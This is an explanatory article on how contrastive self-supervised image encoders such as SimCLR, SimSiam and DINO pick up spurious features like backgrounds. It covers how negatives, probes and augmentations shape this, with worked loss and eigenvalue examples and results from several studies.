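# Spurious features in contrastive self-supervised learning, and what the choice of negatives does to them

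## What is contrastive learning, and what counts as a spurious feature?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. It is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the data themselves. The network, called an encoder, turns each image (or sound clip, or sentence) into a list of numbers, its representation. Training pulls together the representations of two altered copies of one example and pushes apart the representations of different examples. Developers can then use the encoder for tasks where they have few labels. In an influential paper, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) pretrained an encoder without labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then fine-tuned it with 1% of the labels, and the right class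 was among its five best guesses 85.8% of the time.

During the unlabelled stage, nothing indicates which properties of an image will matter later. If cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand in the photographs, an encoder that represents the ground may do about as well in training as one that represents the animal, but it will be worse at recognising a cow on a beach.

### A training step

Many later experiments start from SimCLR, a procedure by Chen and colleagues. Here is one step of it, applied to the cow and camel example.

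The program draws a batch of photographs, among them a cow in a meadow. It makes two copies of each photograph, called views, and alters each copy at random by cropping and resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it. These changes are called augmentations. One view of the cow might show its head and some grass, and the other its hindquarters and more grass. Either view can serve as the anchor, the example under comparison, and the other is then its positive. All views of the other photographs in the batch are its negatives.

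The encoder, here an image network called a ResNet-50, converts each view into 2,048 numbers. A small additional network, the projection head, reduces these to a vector of 128 numbers. The program computes the cosine similarity between each pair of these vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It computes a loss from the similarities, adjusts the weights of both networks slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with the next batch. After training, the developers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

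This scheme uses views of all the other photographs in the batch as negatives, without selecting among them. With N photographs in a batch, each anchor has 2(N−1) negatives, or 16,382 at the largest batch size that Chen and colleagues used. Many of the cow's negatives will be other cows on other meadows. These are false negatives, since they belong to the anchor's class, but the program has no labels to identify them.

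### The loss

The usual loss is InfoNCE. The name comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who trained an encoder to pick out which stretch of speech really followed a given one. For an anchor with similarity s⁺ to its positive and similarities s₁⁻, s₂⁻ and so on to its negatives, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

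where τ is the temperature, a number that the developer sets. A smaller temperature makes the most similar negatives count for more.

Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.8 to its positive, 0.6 to a second cow on grass and 0.1 to a camel on sand, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.6, 1.2 and 0.2. The exponentials are about 4.95, 3.32 and 1.22, which add up to 9.49. The positive's share of that total is 4.95/9.49, or about 0.52, and the loss is its negative natural logarithm, about 0.65.

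*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes InfoNCE as the loss of a classifier that has to find the positive among all the candidates. The fraction is the probability the classifier gives the positive, which here is 52%. Guessing among three candidates would give 33% and a loss of 1.10. The second cow contributes 3.32 to the denominator and the camel only 1.22, so the update pushes the second cow, the harder negative, away nearly three times as strongly. If training moves the similarities to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.0, the loss drops to about 0.38.

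The loss depends only on how similar the views are, not on which features make them similar. Grass in both views of the cow brings them together and separates them from the camel on sand, and so does the animal's shape. Neither feature helps much to separate them from the second cow on grass, which takes some finer detail, such as the markings on the coat or the exact shade of green. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops from one photograph tend to have such similar colours that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart. Colour is then a shortcut, meaning an easily learned feature that lowers the training loss by itself, so that the encoder need not learn others.

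### Methods with and without negatives

Negatives also discourage "collapse", where the encoder gives the same output for every image. Such an encoder is useless, even though it makes all positives perfectly similar. With negatives, its loss stays at the level of guessing (1.10 in the example), because negatives are just as similar as positives. Several methods use no negatives and avoid collapse by other means. Five methods recur in the literature on spurious features.

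- SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, as described above.
- MoCo, the method of He and colleagues, keeps a queue of outputs from recent batches as negatives, and computes them with a second encoder whose weights slowly trail those of the main one.
- SimSiam compares only the two views of one image and, at each update, treats the output for one of them as a constant.
- Barlow Twins works with the cross-correlation between the outputs for the two views and needs no negatives.
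- DINO is a distillation method, in which one network learns to reproduce the output of another, also without negatives.

SimSiam depends on treating one branch's output as a constant when computing gradients. When Chen and He (2020) removed this step in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* and changed nothing else, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance.

*Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the main studies of spurious features in self-supervised encoders, worked mostly with SimSiam, which uses no negatives. Its SimSiam results are therefore evidence about the augmentations and the data, but they cannot show what a different choice of negatives would have done.

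### Spurious for which task?

In supervised learning, the labels determine which features are spurious. If the labels are "cow" and "camel", the animal is the core feature because it determines the label. The ground is a spurious feature because it goes with the animal in most of the training photographs but does not determine the label. Without labels, the animal and the ground are two properties that tend to occur together, and there is no reason to prefer either. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore define spurious features in terms of the task the encoder will later be used for, as features that correlate strongly with the core features in most of the training set but are of no use for that task.

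Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. An ecologist who wants to map vegetation from the same photographs needs the grass, and for her the cow is the distraction. In speech, van den Oord and colleagues trained one encoder on recordings of 251 people. A simple classifier on top of the encoder identified the speaker 97.4% of the time, and another identified which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken 64.6% of the time. Speaker identification relies on differences between voices that transcription should ignore. A training method that removed those differences would improve the encoder for transcription but ruin it for speaker identification, so removing spurious features before the task is known requires a guess about the task.

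Once there is a task, every example has a class (cow or camel) and a spurious attribute (grass or sand), which together define four groups. Cows on grass and camels on sand are called aligned examples because they follow the association between class and attribute. The other two groups, cows on sand and camels on grass, are called conflicting examples, and they are a small minority in most of the data sets in this field.

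### Encoded, outweighing, or lost

The claim that an encoder "learns spurious features" can mean at least three things, and the literature often doesn't distinguish them. A toy encoder shows the differences. It outputs two numbers, one for the ground (+3 for grass, −3 for sand) and one for the animal (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel).

The spurious feature is encoded, meaning that the ground can be identified from the output. This alone is not a fault. The speech encoder's output contains information about both the voice and the words, and a user can extract whichever they need.

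The toy encoder also gives the spurious feature more weight than the core feature, since the number for the ground is three times as large as the number for the animal. A cow on grass (3, 1) therefore lies nearer to a camel on grass (3, −1) than to a cow on sand (−3, 1). Hamidieh and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model, in which training recovers both features but at different sizes. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about real encoders. It argues that easily learned attributes occupy the directions in which representations vary most, and that a classifier trained by gradient descent picks up those directions first.

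The core feature is lost if the encoder's output contains no information about the animal. A cow on grass and a camel on grass then give the same output, and no later classifier can separate them, however good its labels. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) define this strictly. An encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes a feature if different values lead to outputs that never overlap. Most real encoders presumably fall somewhere between these two extremes.

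Some papers use "suppression" more loosely than the definition. Zhu and colleagues apply it when a representation has become less discriminative for an attribute, which is a matter of degree. Hamidieh and colleagues introduce their model to study why the core feature "can be suppressed", although both features are present in their own result. Whether the core feature is outweighed or missing matters in practice, because a user can correct for an outweighed feature by training the final classifier on better data, but has to retrain the encoder if the feature is missing.

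### How to test an encoder

Researchers usually test an encoder with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its output with labelled examples, and measure the classifier's accuracy on new examples. Average accuracy can hide reliance on spurious features. For example, a test set of 1,000 photographs might contain 475 cows on grass, 475 camels on sand, 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. A classifier that uses only the ground would get 95% of the photographs right but misclassify every cow on sand and every camel on grass. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, which is zero in this example.

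The result also depends on which labelled examples the probe is trained on. Suppose a probe on the two-number encoder is trained only on aligned examples, with cows at (3, 1) and camels at (−3, −1). Both numbers predict the label, and the probe weights them in proportion to their size, three to one. A cow on sand, at (−3, 1), then scores 3 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −8, and the probe classifies it as a camel. If the probe is instead trained on equal numbers of examples from all four groups, the ground no longer predicts the label, so its weight goes to zero and the probe classifies all four groups correctly. Worst-group accuracy is 0% with the first probe and 100% with the second, even though the encoder is the same.

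A probe trained on biased labels measures the accuracy that a user with only biased data would get, which is a common situation. A probe trained on group-balanced labels measures whether a linear classifier can still use the core feature. If the biased probe has low accuracy, the core feature may still be intact but small. Low accuracy from the balanced probe is more serious because it suggests that the feature is lost or very faint.

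The two main empirical studies differ in the data used to train the probe. Hamidieh and colleagues pretrained on biased data but balanced the groups for the probe by discarding examples from the large groups. Zhu and colleagues used the same biased training set for both pretraining and the probe, reasoning that the association will often persist in the later task. The two studies' accuracies are therefore not comparable, even on data sets they share.

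Neither probe shows exactly what the encoder has learned. Balancing requires knowing the spurious attribute and having labels for it, and it shrinks the training set. Results also depend on the probe's settings. On one set of celebrity photographs, Hamidieh and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 77.5% just by adding a penalty on large weights in the linear classifier. A linear probe also misses information that the encoder represents nonlinearly. When van den Oord and colleagues added one hidden layer to their classifier of speech sounds, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained entirely with labels. Low accuracy from a linear probe is therefore evidence that a feature is hard to extract linearly, but only weak evidence that the encoder has discarded it.

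### The test sets

Six collections build in an association between a class and an attribute, or inherit one from the world.

- Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds, mostly against the matching background of land or water.
- CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which 24% of the women have but only 2% of the men.
- MetaShift, in the version relevant here, asks for cats or dogs, with an indoor or outdoor background as the spurious attribute.
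- Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits in two classes, in which the colour of the digit goes with the class.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10 pairs each of ten kinds of object with its own type of image noise, in 95% to 99.5% of the training images, and scrambles the pairing in the test images.
- MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 chest X-rays, and the task is to say whether an image is free of medical findings, which is true of 32% of patients under 90 but 16% of those over 90.

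The strength of the association varies widely between datasets. At its extreme setting, corrupted CIFAR-10 has 228 conflicting images and 44,832 aligned ones. The association between age and illness in MIMIC-CXR is much weaker, and "spurious" is a slightly awkward word for it because older patients really are ill more often. But age does not determine what a particular X-ray shows, and a classifier that relied on it would make mistakes on healthy older patients and sick younger ones.

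Robinson and colleagues used two further sets, both artificial.

- Trifeature has images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each and 100 images for every combination.
- STL-digits overlays a photograph of an object with nine copies of a randomly chosen handwritten digit.

The features in these two sets vary independently. In Trifeature, for example, colour does not predict shape, so an encoder has no spurious association to pick up. Researchers can still use the sets to study competition between features, by testing whether an encoder that could tell images apart by an easy feature still learns a harder one.

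## Do contrastive models pick up spurious associations?

Two groups of researchers pretrained encoders without labels on data with a built-in association, then measured how well a linear probe could recognise the core feature. Both found low accuracy on examples that conflicted with the association. The association explains only part of the low accuracy, because one group trained some of its encoders on very few photographs and the other trained its probe on biased labels.

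### Encoders trained from scratch

Hamidieh and colleagues trained a separate encoder on each of five data sets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, coloured MNIST and Spurious CIFAR-10, in which each picture has lines across it whose colour correlates with the kind of object. They used a ResNet-50 for CelebA and the smaller ResNet-18 for the others. Each network started from random weights, so everything it learned came from the biased, unlabelled images. The researchers tested the encoders with the group-balanced probe described earlier and, for comparison, trained the same kind of network with labels. The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

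| Data set | SimSiam | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.9 / 77.5 | 82.1 / 76.7 | 91.9 / 81.7 |
| Coloured MNIST | 82.1 / 80.7 | 82.5 / 81.7 | 98.4 / 94.9 |
| MetaShift | 55.8 / 42.3 | 55.1 / 45.5 | 89.8 / 83.5 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 75.1 / 43.4 | 69.3 / 36.5 | 89.9 / 79.6 |
| Waterbirds | 50.7 / 48.3 | 47.5 / 43.8 | 67.9 / 41.1 |

Spurious CIFAR-10 shows the pattern most clearly. A probe on the SimSiam encoder reaches 75% accuracy on average but only 43% in the worst group, even though line colour did not predict the class in the probe's training data. Some of this gap would appear without any spurious feature, because ten classes make at least twenty groups, and the lowest of twenty accuracies will be well below the average. But the network trained with labels has the same number of groups and a gap of only 10 points, compared with 32 for SimSiam. The SimSiam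 figure is unstable, though, with a margin of plus or minus 8.9 points.

The Waterbirds figures are harder to interpret. Guessing between two classes gives 50%, so an average of 50.7% means the probe could hardly tell land birds from water birds on any background. A likely reason is that the training set is small. The group sizes in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) add up to 4,795 photographs, 240 of them conflicting. ImageNet has more than 250 times as many photographs. Even the network trained with labels got only 41.1% in its worst group, lower than SimSiam's score.

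*Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Hamidieh and colleagues, includes a second probe that predicts the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, this probe identified the background with 87.4% accuracy, while the probe for bird type reached 56.2%. The encoder therefore captures the background, but the bird type is lost or very faint in the representation.

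However, the association between bird and background does not seem to be the cause. The same workshop paper repeated the pretraining on a version of Waterbirds with equal groups, where the background carries no information about the bird. The two probes then reached 85.3% and 55.5%, almost the same as before. Equalising the groups leaves very few photographs, so this is a rough test. Still, it suggests that the encoder represents the background because land and water are easy to tell apart, whether or not they are associated with a type of bird.

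MetaShift doesn't fit the simple account either. SimSiam's average accuracy of 55.8% is close to guessing, although the network trained with labels reached 89.8% on the same photographs. If the encoder had learned the indoor or outdoor background instead of the animal, a probe should identify the background easily. In the workshop version, the probes got 65.0% for the background and 66.6% for the animal, so the encoder captured both about equally poorly. On CelebA and coloured MNIST, SimSiam's gaps between average and worst-group accuracy are small, at 4.4 and 1.4 points, and the network trained with labels has larger gaps on both.

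Hamidieh and colleagues also ran an experiment on photographs without an artificial association. They trained SimSiam on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes whose objects usually appear in surroundings that help identify them, and trained the probe on a subset chosen to balance the strength of those cues. The probe classified 79.5% of the test images correctly. When the researchers painted over the whole rectangle around the object, which removes its shape as well as its colour and texture, accuracy was still 53.5%, compared with about 7% for guessing. The encoder therefore holds a lot of information about the surroundings, and the probe uses it. The encoder also holds information about the object, since accuracy is 26 points higher when the object is visible.

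The exact figures should be read with some caution. Hamidieh and colleagues give SimSiam's baseline on coloured MNIST as 80.7% in their main results but 75.4% in a table on resampling the groups. The second figure is probably a slip, because the differences in that table are consistent only with a baseline of 80.7%, and 75.4% is the accuracy they report elsewhere for one of the resampled versions. There is a larger discrepancy with the earlier workshop version of the work, which reported a worst-group accuracy of 37.6% for SimSiam on coloured MNIST, less than half the later figure, with the same type of network and also a balanced probe. Training settings evidently matter a great deal at this scale.

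### Stronger associations

To vary the strength of the association, Zhu and colleagues trained SimCLR with a ResNet-50 on four versions of corrupted CIFAR-10, in which 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% of the images were aligned. A classifier that relied on the noise alone would get about 10% of the test images right. As the association grew stronger, accuracy fell from 44.08% to 36.60%, 29.74% and 22.99%. The number of images and the types of noise hardly change between versions, so the stronger association must have caused the 21-point fall.

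It is less clear how much the association itself harms performance. Zhu and colleagues give no result for an encoder trained on images with unrelated noise. They applied every type of noise at its highest strength, which would make the objects hard to recognise under any conditions, so some of the 56 points lost at the 95% setting must come from the strength of the noise.

The biased probe is a second complication, because the noise helped it fit its training labels. The fall from 44% to 23% therefore reflects both the encoder's bias and the probe's. Two other measurements by Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem because they use no labels or probe.

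For the first, they tracked how similar the encoder's outputs were for two views of the same image during training. The similarity rose sooner for aligned images than for conflicting ones. The encoder evidently treats the two kinds differently during pretraining, before anyone has chosen a downstream task.

The second measurement shows how many directions the representations vary in. The encoder represents each image as a point in a space with many dimensions, and singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the points spread out most and measures the spread along each. At 99.5% aligned, the spread fell off much faster after the first few directions than at 95%, so the stronger association left most of the variation in a handful of directions. Such an encoder can still contain information about the object, but probably in the directions with little spread, which a probe learns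 to use slowly.

Zhu and colleagues compared subgroups in real photographs and X-rays. The CelebA probe identified 88.7% of the blond women but only 37.2% of the blond men. Its blond labels were correct 81.9% of the time for women and 63.8% for men. On MIMIC-CXR, the probe identified 72.3% of the X-rays without medical findings among patients under 90 and 31.6% among those over 90. Its no-finding labels were correct 62.3% of the time for the younger group and 37.4% for the older group.

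These gaps overstate the encoder's flaws. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so a good classifier needs stronger evidence to label a man blond and will miss more blond men. AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random blond person higher than a random person who is not blond. The AUC was 97.9% for women and 95.1% for men, a much smaller gap. For the X-rays, it was 82.3% for younger patients and 73.8% for older ones. That gap is larger, but X-rays of very old patients may simply be harder to read.

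### Do methods without negatives escape?

If negatives caused the problem, methods that do without them should be less affected. Zhu and colleagues ran SimCLR and three methods without negatives on corrupted CIFAR-10, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Negatives | 95% aligned | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | yes | 44.08 | 36.60 | 29.74 | 22.99 |
| Barlow Twins | no | 47.80 | 37.66 | 30.43 | 22.11 |
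| SimSiam | no | 21.17 | 17.72 | 15.52 | 13.49 |
| DINO | no | 52.79 | 42.40 | 36.09 | 30.33 |

All four methods lose accuracy at every step as the spurious association becomes stronger, and SimCLR's results lie between those of the methods without negatives. Zhu and colleagues conclude that DINO is more robust than the others and that SimSiam is badly affected.

The comparison cannot show what negatives contribute, because the methods also differ in their losses and in how they avoid collapse. Zhu and colleagues describe their training settings only for SimCLR, so it is also unclear how well they tuned the other three. An experiment that isolated the effect of the negatives would keep the network, augmentations and loss the same and change only which examples the anchor is pushed away from.

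SimSiam's result is especially doubtful. At 95% alignment its accuracy is only about twice chance, and without a baseline on unbiased data we can't tell whether the association caused this or SimSiam simply trained badly on these images. Hamidieh and colleagues' results suggest bad training, because in their experiments SimSiam was within a few points of SimCLR on most data sets and did better on Spurious CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds.

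Between the weakest and the strongest association, SimCLR loses 62% of its accuracy above the 10% that guessing would achieve. Barlow Twins loses 68%, SimSiam 69% and DINO, still the best, 52%. By this measure SimSiam is about as sensitive to the association as Barlow Twins, even though its accuracy is far lower throughout.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image rather than by comparing examples. On CelebA, the minority of blond men again lagged behind in training. The problem can therefore arise without negatives, but these results don't show whether a better choice of negatives could reduce it.

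### The last-layer objection

Low worst-group accuracy may be due more to the final classifier than to the encoder. Kirichenko and colleagues argued this for networks trained with labels. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where it reached 73.8% accuracy in the worst group. When they replaced the land or water in the test images with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

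To fix this, they replaced the last layer with a new one fit on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) measured the effect more widely in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. They also tested group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst. It reached 90.6% by itself and 90.0% with a new last layer. Group DRO had improved how the last layer weighted the features but hardly changed the features themselves.

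Kirichenko and colleagues also tested how strong a spurious association must be before a network loses the core feature. The top half of each image held the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half held the core feature, which was one of two harder-to-distinguish digits, one of two kinds of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top half predicted the label perfectly in training, the network misclassified every test image in at least one group where the halves conflicted. With a new last layer, it could still classify the bottom half with high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. When the top half predicted the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the network with a new last layer classified all three almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

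This objection applies to Zhu and colleagues, who used a biased probe. A balanced probe might have recovered much of the accuracy their encoder appeared to lose. They answer that, in practice, retraining the last layer requires the user to know about the association, and that one encoder may serve many tasks with different associations.

Hamidieh and colleagues have a stronger reply, because they trained their probe on balanced data from the start and large gaps remained. They conclude that, unlike in supervised learning, retraining the last layer on balanced data is not enough. Their supervised network is a fair comparison because it had the same architecture and training images. It beat SimSiam in the worst group by 41 points on MetaShift and 36 on Spurious CIFAR-10, so those images contained a usable core feature that SimSiam had failed to extract. The supervised network led by only 4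 points on CelebA, and SimSiam did better on Waterbirds.

The Waterbirds results also show how much the objection depends on pretraining, because a new last layer can only reweight features that the network has already learned. The networks that reached about 91% were first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and then on biased images. The network that Hamidieh and colleagues trained from scratch with labels reached 41.1% with a balanced probe.

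Labels probably also matter because, in supervised training, the spurious feature predicts the wrong label for the conflicting examples, so the network can lower its loss by learning the core feature. Contrastive training lacks this signal. The network only has to tell a bird on the wrong background apart from other images, and it can use any feature that distinguishes them.

The two positions therefore apply to different encoders. A network with broad pretraining, or one trained with labels on enough data, usually still encodes the core feature, and the last layer is the main problem. For a small encoder trained from scratch without labels, training the last layer on balanced data is often not enough.

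### Large pretrained encoders

Most users start from an encoder that someone else has trained on a large dataset. Hamidieh and colleagues tested several of these, all with a ResNet-50. Compared with training from scratch, pretraining SimCLR on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy from 43.8% to 78.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.5% to 79.7% on MetaShift, and from 76.7% to 87.2% on CelebA. SimSiam improved similarly, reaching 79.3% on Waterbirds. A network trained on ImageNet with labels did better than both on Waterbirds, at 84.3%, but worse on CelebA, at 79.4%, so the large disadvantage of training without labels had mostly disappeared.

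Hamidieh and colleagues expected this improvement because their test images resemble those in ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues point out that satellite photographs and chest X-rays look nothing like ImageNet, so a network has to learn the relevant features from the biased data itself. Their best network, a modern one trained with labels, had a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds but only 50% on satellite images. The satellite task is harder in any case, with 62 types of land use and buildings to distinguish, but the gap is a reason not to generalise from Waterbirds to other kinds of images.

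CLIP is an encoder trained contrastively on images and their captions, with an image's own caption as its positive and other captions as negatives. Hamidieh and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy at 81.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA. The workshop version shows how much such figures depend on the probe. With the same frozen encoder, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 17.0% when the probe was trained on the original data and 81.1% when it was trained on equal groups. On Waterbirds, the same change raised it from 45.1% to 74.0%. The last-layer objection therefore largely holds for CLIP, because hair colour was available in the representation and the biased probe failed to use it.

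The probe can also improve without group labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) examines whitening, which rescales the encoder's output so that it varies equally in every direction and the directions are uncorrelated. A feature then gets no extra weight just because the encoder represents it with larger numbers, as the toy encoder did with the ground. Whitening improved worst-group accuracy in the paper's main comparison, and tests with a DINO encoder on Waterbirds and CelebA gave similar results. On CelebA, giving each output number the same spread worked about as well. These results fit Zhu and colleagues' explanation that spurious features occupy the directions with the most variation.

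Recent measurements suggest that larger encoders do better. *$A^2$* (2026), a paper on choosing which part of an image to show an encoder, includes Waterbirds results for DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also uses no negatives. With a crop from the centre of each picture, the small version (21 million parameters) reached 78.7% accuracy in the worst group and the largest (1.1 billion) reached 94.9%, both without group labels. The largest model's result is slightly above the 92.9% that the paper lists for a supervised ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer, which did require group labels.

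Some of that success comes from the crop. The birds in Waterbirds tend to be in the middle of the picture, so a central crop removes much of the background before the image reaches the encoder. With random crops, the small version scored only 32.4% on the worst group, 46 points lower than with central crops. That difference is larger than the 16 points between the two sizes of encoder, so the largest version's near-perfect score is weak evidence that it doesn't use the background.

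The evidence for the newest model in this family is more indirect. *DINOv3* (2025) reports linear probes trained on ImageNet and tested on images that differ from it. DINOv3's accuracy was 13 points higher than DINOv2's on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, and 10 points higher on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. An encoder that depended heavily on typical surroundings would do badly on ObjectNet, so the gain is encouraging. But these are average accuracies, which can rise without any improvement on the worst group.

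Larger networks are more robust only under some conditions. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks of 3.4 to 101 million parameters on images and text. Larger networks had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 40 points, but only when the researchers balanced the classes in a suitable way. Otherwise, they did no better or even worse. The researchers retrained whole networks with labels, so the finding may not carry over to frozen contrastive encoders, but it does show that a larger network can still learn the bias in the data used for the final task.

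The large encoders all learned from broad collections, but researchers tested them only on associations built into other, much smaller data sets. The results show that broad pretraining provides good features for birds, pets and hair colour, but not what happens when the association holds across the pretraining collection itself, as it would if nearly all the cows in it stood on grass. Hamidieh and colleagues could not test their method at that scale because the large collections have no labels for spurious features.

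## How do augmentations favour the spurious feature?

On the version of Waterbirds with equal groups, the background no longer predicted the bird, yet SimSiam's encoder still captured the background well and the bird hardly at all. The augmentations might explain this result, since an association in the data can't. They determine what the two views of a photograph have in common, and therefore what an encoder can use to match them. For example, a small crop from a photograph of a cow in a meadow often shows grass but no cow.

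### The augmentation graph

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen et al., 2021) describes contrastive training with an augmentation graph. Every possible view is a node, and the weight of the link between two views is the probability that augmentation produces both of them from the same randomly drawn photograph.

Two views are directly linked if the same photograph can yield both, such as views of a cow's head and its hindquarters. No single photograph yields both a view of the cow and a view of a camel, but a patch of plain grass can connect them, because it can come from either the cow's photograph or a photograph of a camel on grass. The more such chains of links there are between two groups of images, the closer together training places them. This graph of links is an idealisation, because two real photographs never yield exactly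 the same patch, but a network will usually give nearly identical patches nearly identical representations.

HaoChen and colleagues use the graph to explain why contrastive learning works. If the views of each class form a well-connected part of the graph, a linear probe can recover the classes. Hamidieh and colleagues ask what happens when the well-connected parts follow the background instead. They average the link weights between pairs of groups and distinguish three cases:

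- Spurious connectivity links groups with the same spurious attribute but different classes, such as cows on grass and camels on grass.
- Invariant connectivity links groups of the same class with different attributes, such as cows on grass and cows on sand.
- Opposite connectivity links groups that differ in both, such as cows on grass and camels on sand.

### Measuring the links

Nobody can compute these probabilities for real photographs, so Hamidieh and colleagues estimated them with classifiers, adapting a procedure from *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For each pair of groups, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's representations to tell the two groups apart, then tested it on heavily augmented images. If augmentation often makes images from one group look like images from the other, the classifier will make many mistakes. The table shows the average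 error rates in per cent.

| Data set | Spurious | Invariant | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| MetaShift | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| CelebA | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

On Waterbirds, the classifiers confused land birds with water birds on the same background 25.3% of the time, but confused birds of the same type on different backgrounds only 11.2% of the time. Spurious connectivity is higher than invariant connectivity on all four data sets, although the difference is small on MetaShift.

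The error rates are only a proxy, because a classifier may also confuse two kinds of bird that CLIP represents similarly, whatever the augmentation does. The table gives no error rates for unaltered images, so it doesn't show how much of the 25.3% comes from augmentation. The measurements also used SimSiam's standard set of augmentations without blurring, while the encoders trained on the standard set without colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour.

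The connectivity values also don't predict which encoders do badly. Coloured MNIST has by far the largest difference between spurious and invariant connectivity, yet SimSiam had its best worst-group accuracy on that dataset. SimSiam did little better than guessing on MetaShift, which has the smallest difference. Other properties of the data, such as how hard the core feature is to learn, must matter at least as much.

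Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the measurement using the SimSiam encoders' representations instead of CLIP's. On Waterbirds, spurious connectivity rose to 44.9%, so the classifiers could barely tell the two types of bird apart on the same background. Invariant connectivity was 9.4%. This fits the idea that training merges groups that share a background, but a poorly trained encoder that had learned little beyond the background would produce similar numbers.

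### Four groups, worked through

A small example shows how unequal links bias a representation. Suppose there are equal numbers of cows on grass, camels on grass, cows on sand and camels on sand, so that background and class are not associated. Each entry in the table is the weight of the link between two groups.

| | Cow, grass | Camel, grass | Cow, sand | Camel, sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
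| Camel, grass | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cow, sand | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Camel, sand | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The link strength between views is 0.60 within the same group, 0.25 between groups that share only a background, 0.10 between groups that share only a class, and 0.05 between groups that share neither.

HaoChen and colleagues proposed a loss, the spectral contrastive loss, that makes this case solvable by hand. Call the table A, and let F be a matrix whose rows are the representations f of the groups. Up to a constant, the loss is

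$$\lVert A - FF^\top \rVert^2 = \sum_{x,x'} \left(A_{xx'} - f_x \cdot f_{x'}\right)^2$$

Expanding the square gives one term that falls when strongly linked views have similar representations. Another term, which serves as the loss on negative pairs, pushes the representations of all pairs of views, linked or not, towards right angles.

The solution depends on the eigenvectors of A. Each eigenvector assigns a number to each of the four groups, and A multiplies all four numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. The eigenvector for the background assigns +1 to both grass groups and −1 to both sand groups. Multiplying the first row of the table by this pattern gives 0.60 + 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.70. The other rows also give 0.70 times their group's own value, so the background has eigenvalue 0.70. With +1 for cows and −1 for camels, the first row gives 0.60 − 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.40, the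 eigenvalue of the class. A constant pattern has eigenvalue 1.00. The remaining pattern separates cows on grass and camels on sand from the other two groups, and has eigenvalue 0.30.

The best representation with a given number of dimensions keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. With two dimensions, it keeps the constant and the background. The loss is the sum of the squared eigenvalues it omits, 0.40² + 0.30² = 0.25. Keeping the class instead of the background would raise the loss to 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. The encoder therefore gives a cow on grass and a camel on grass the same representation, and no classifier that uses this representation can separate them.

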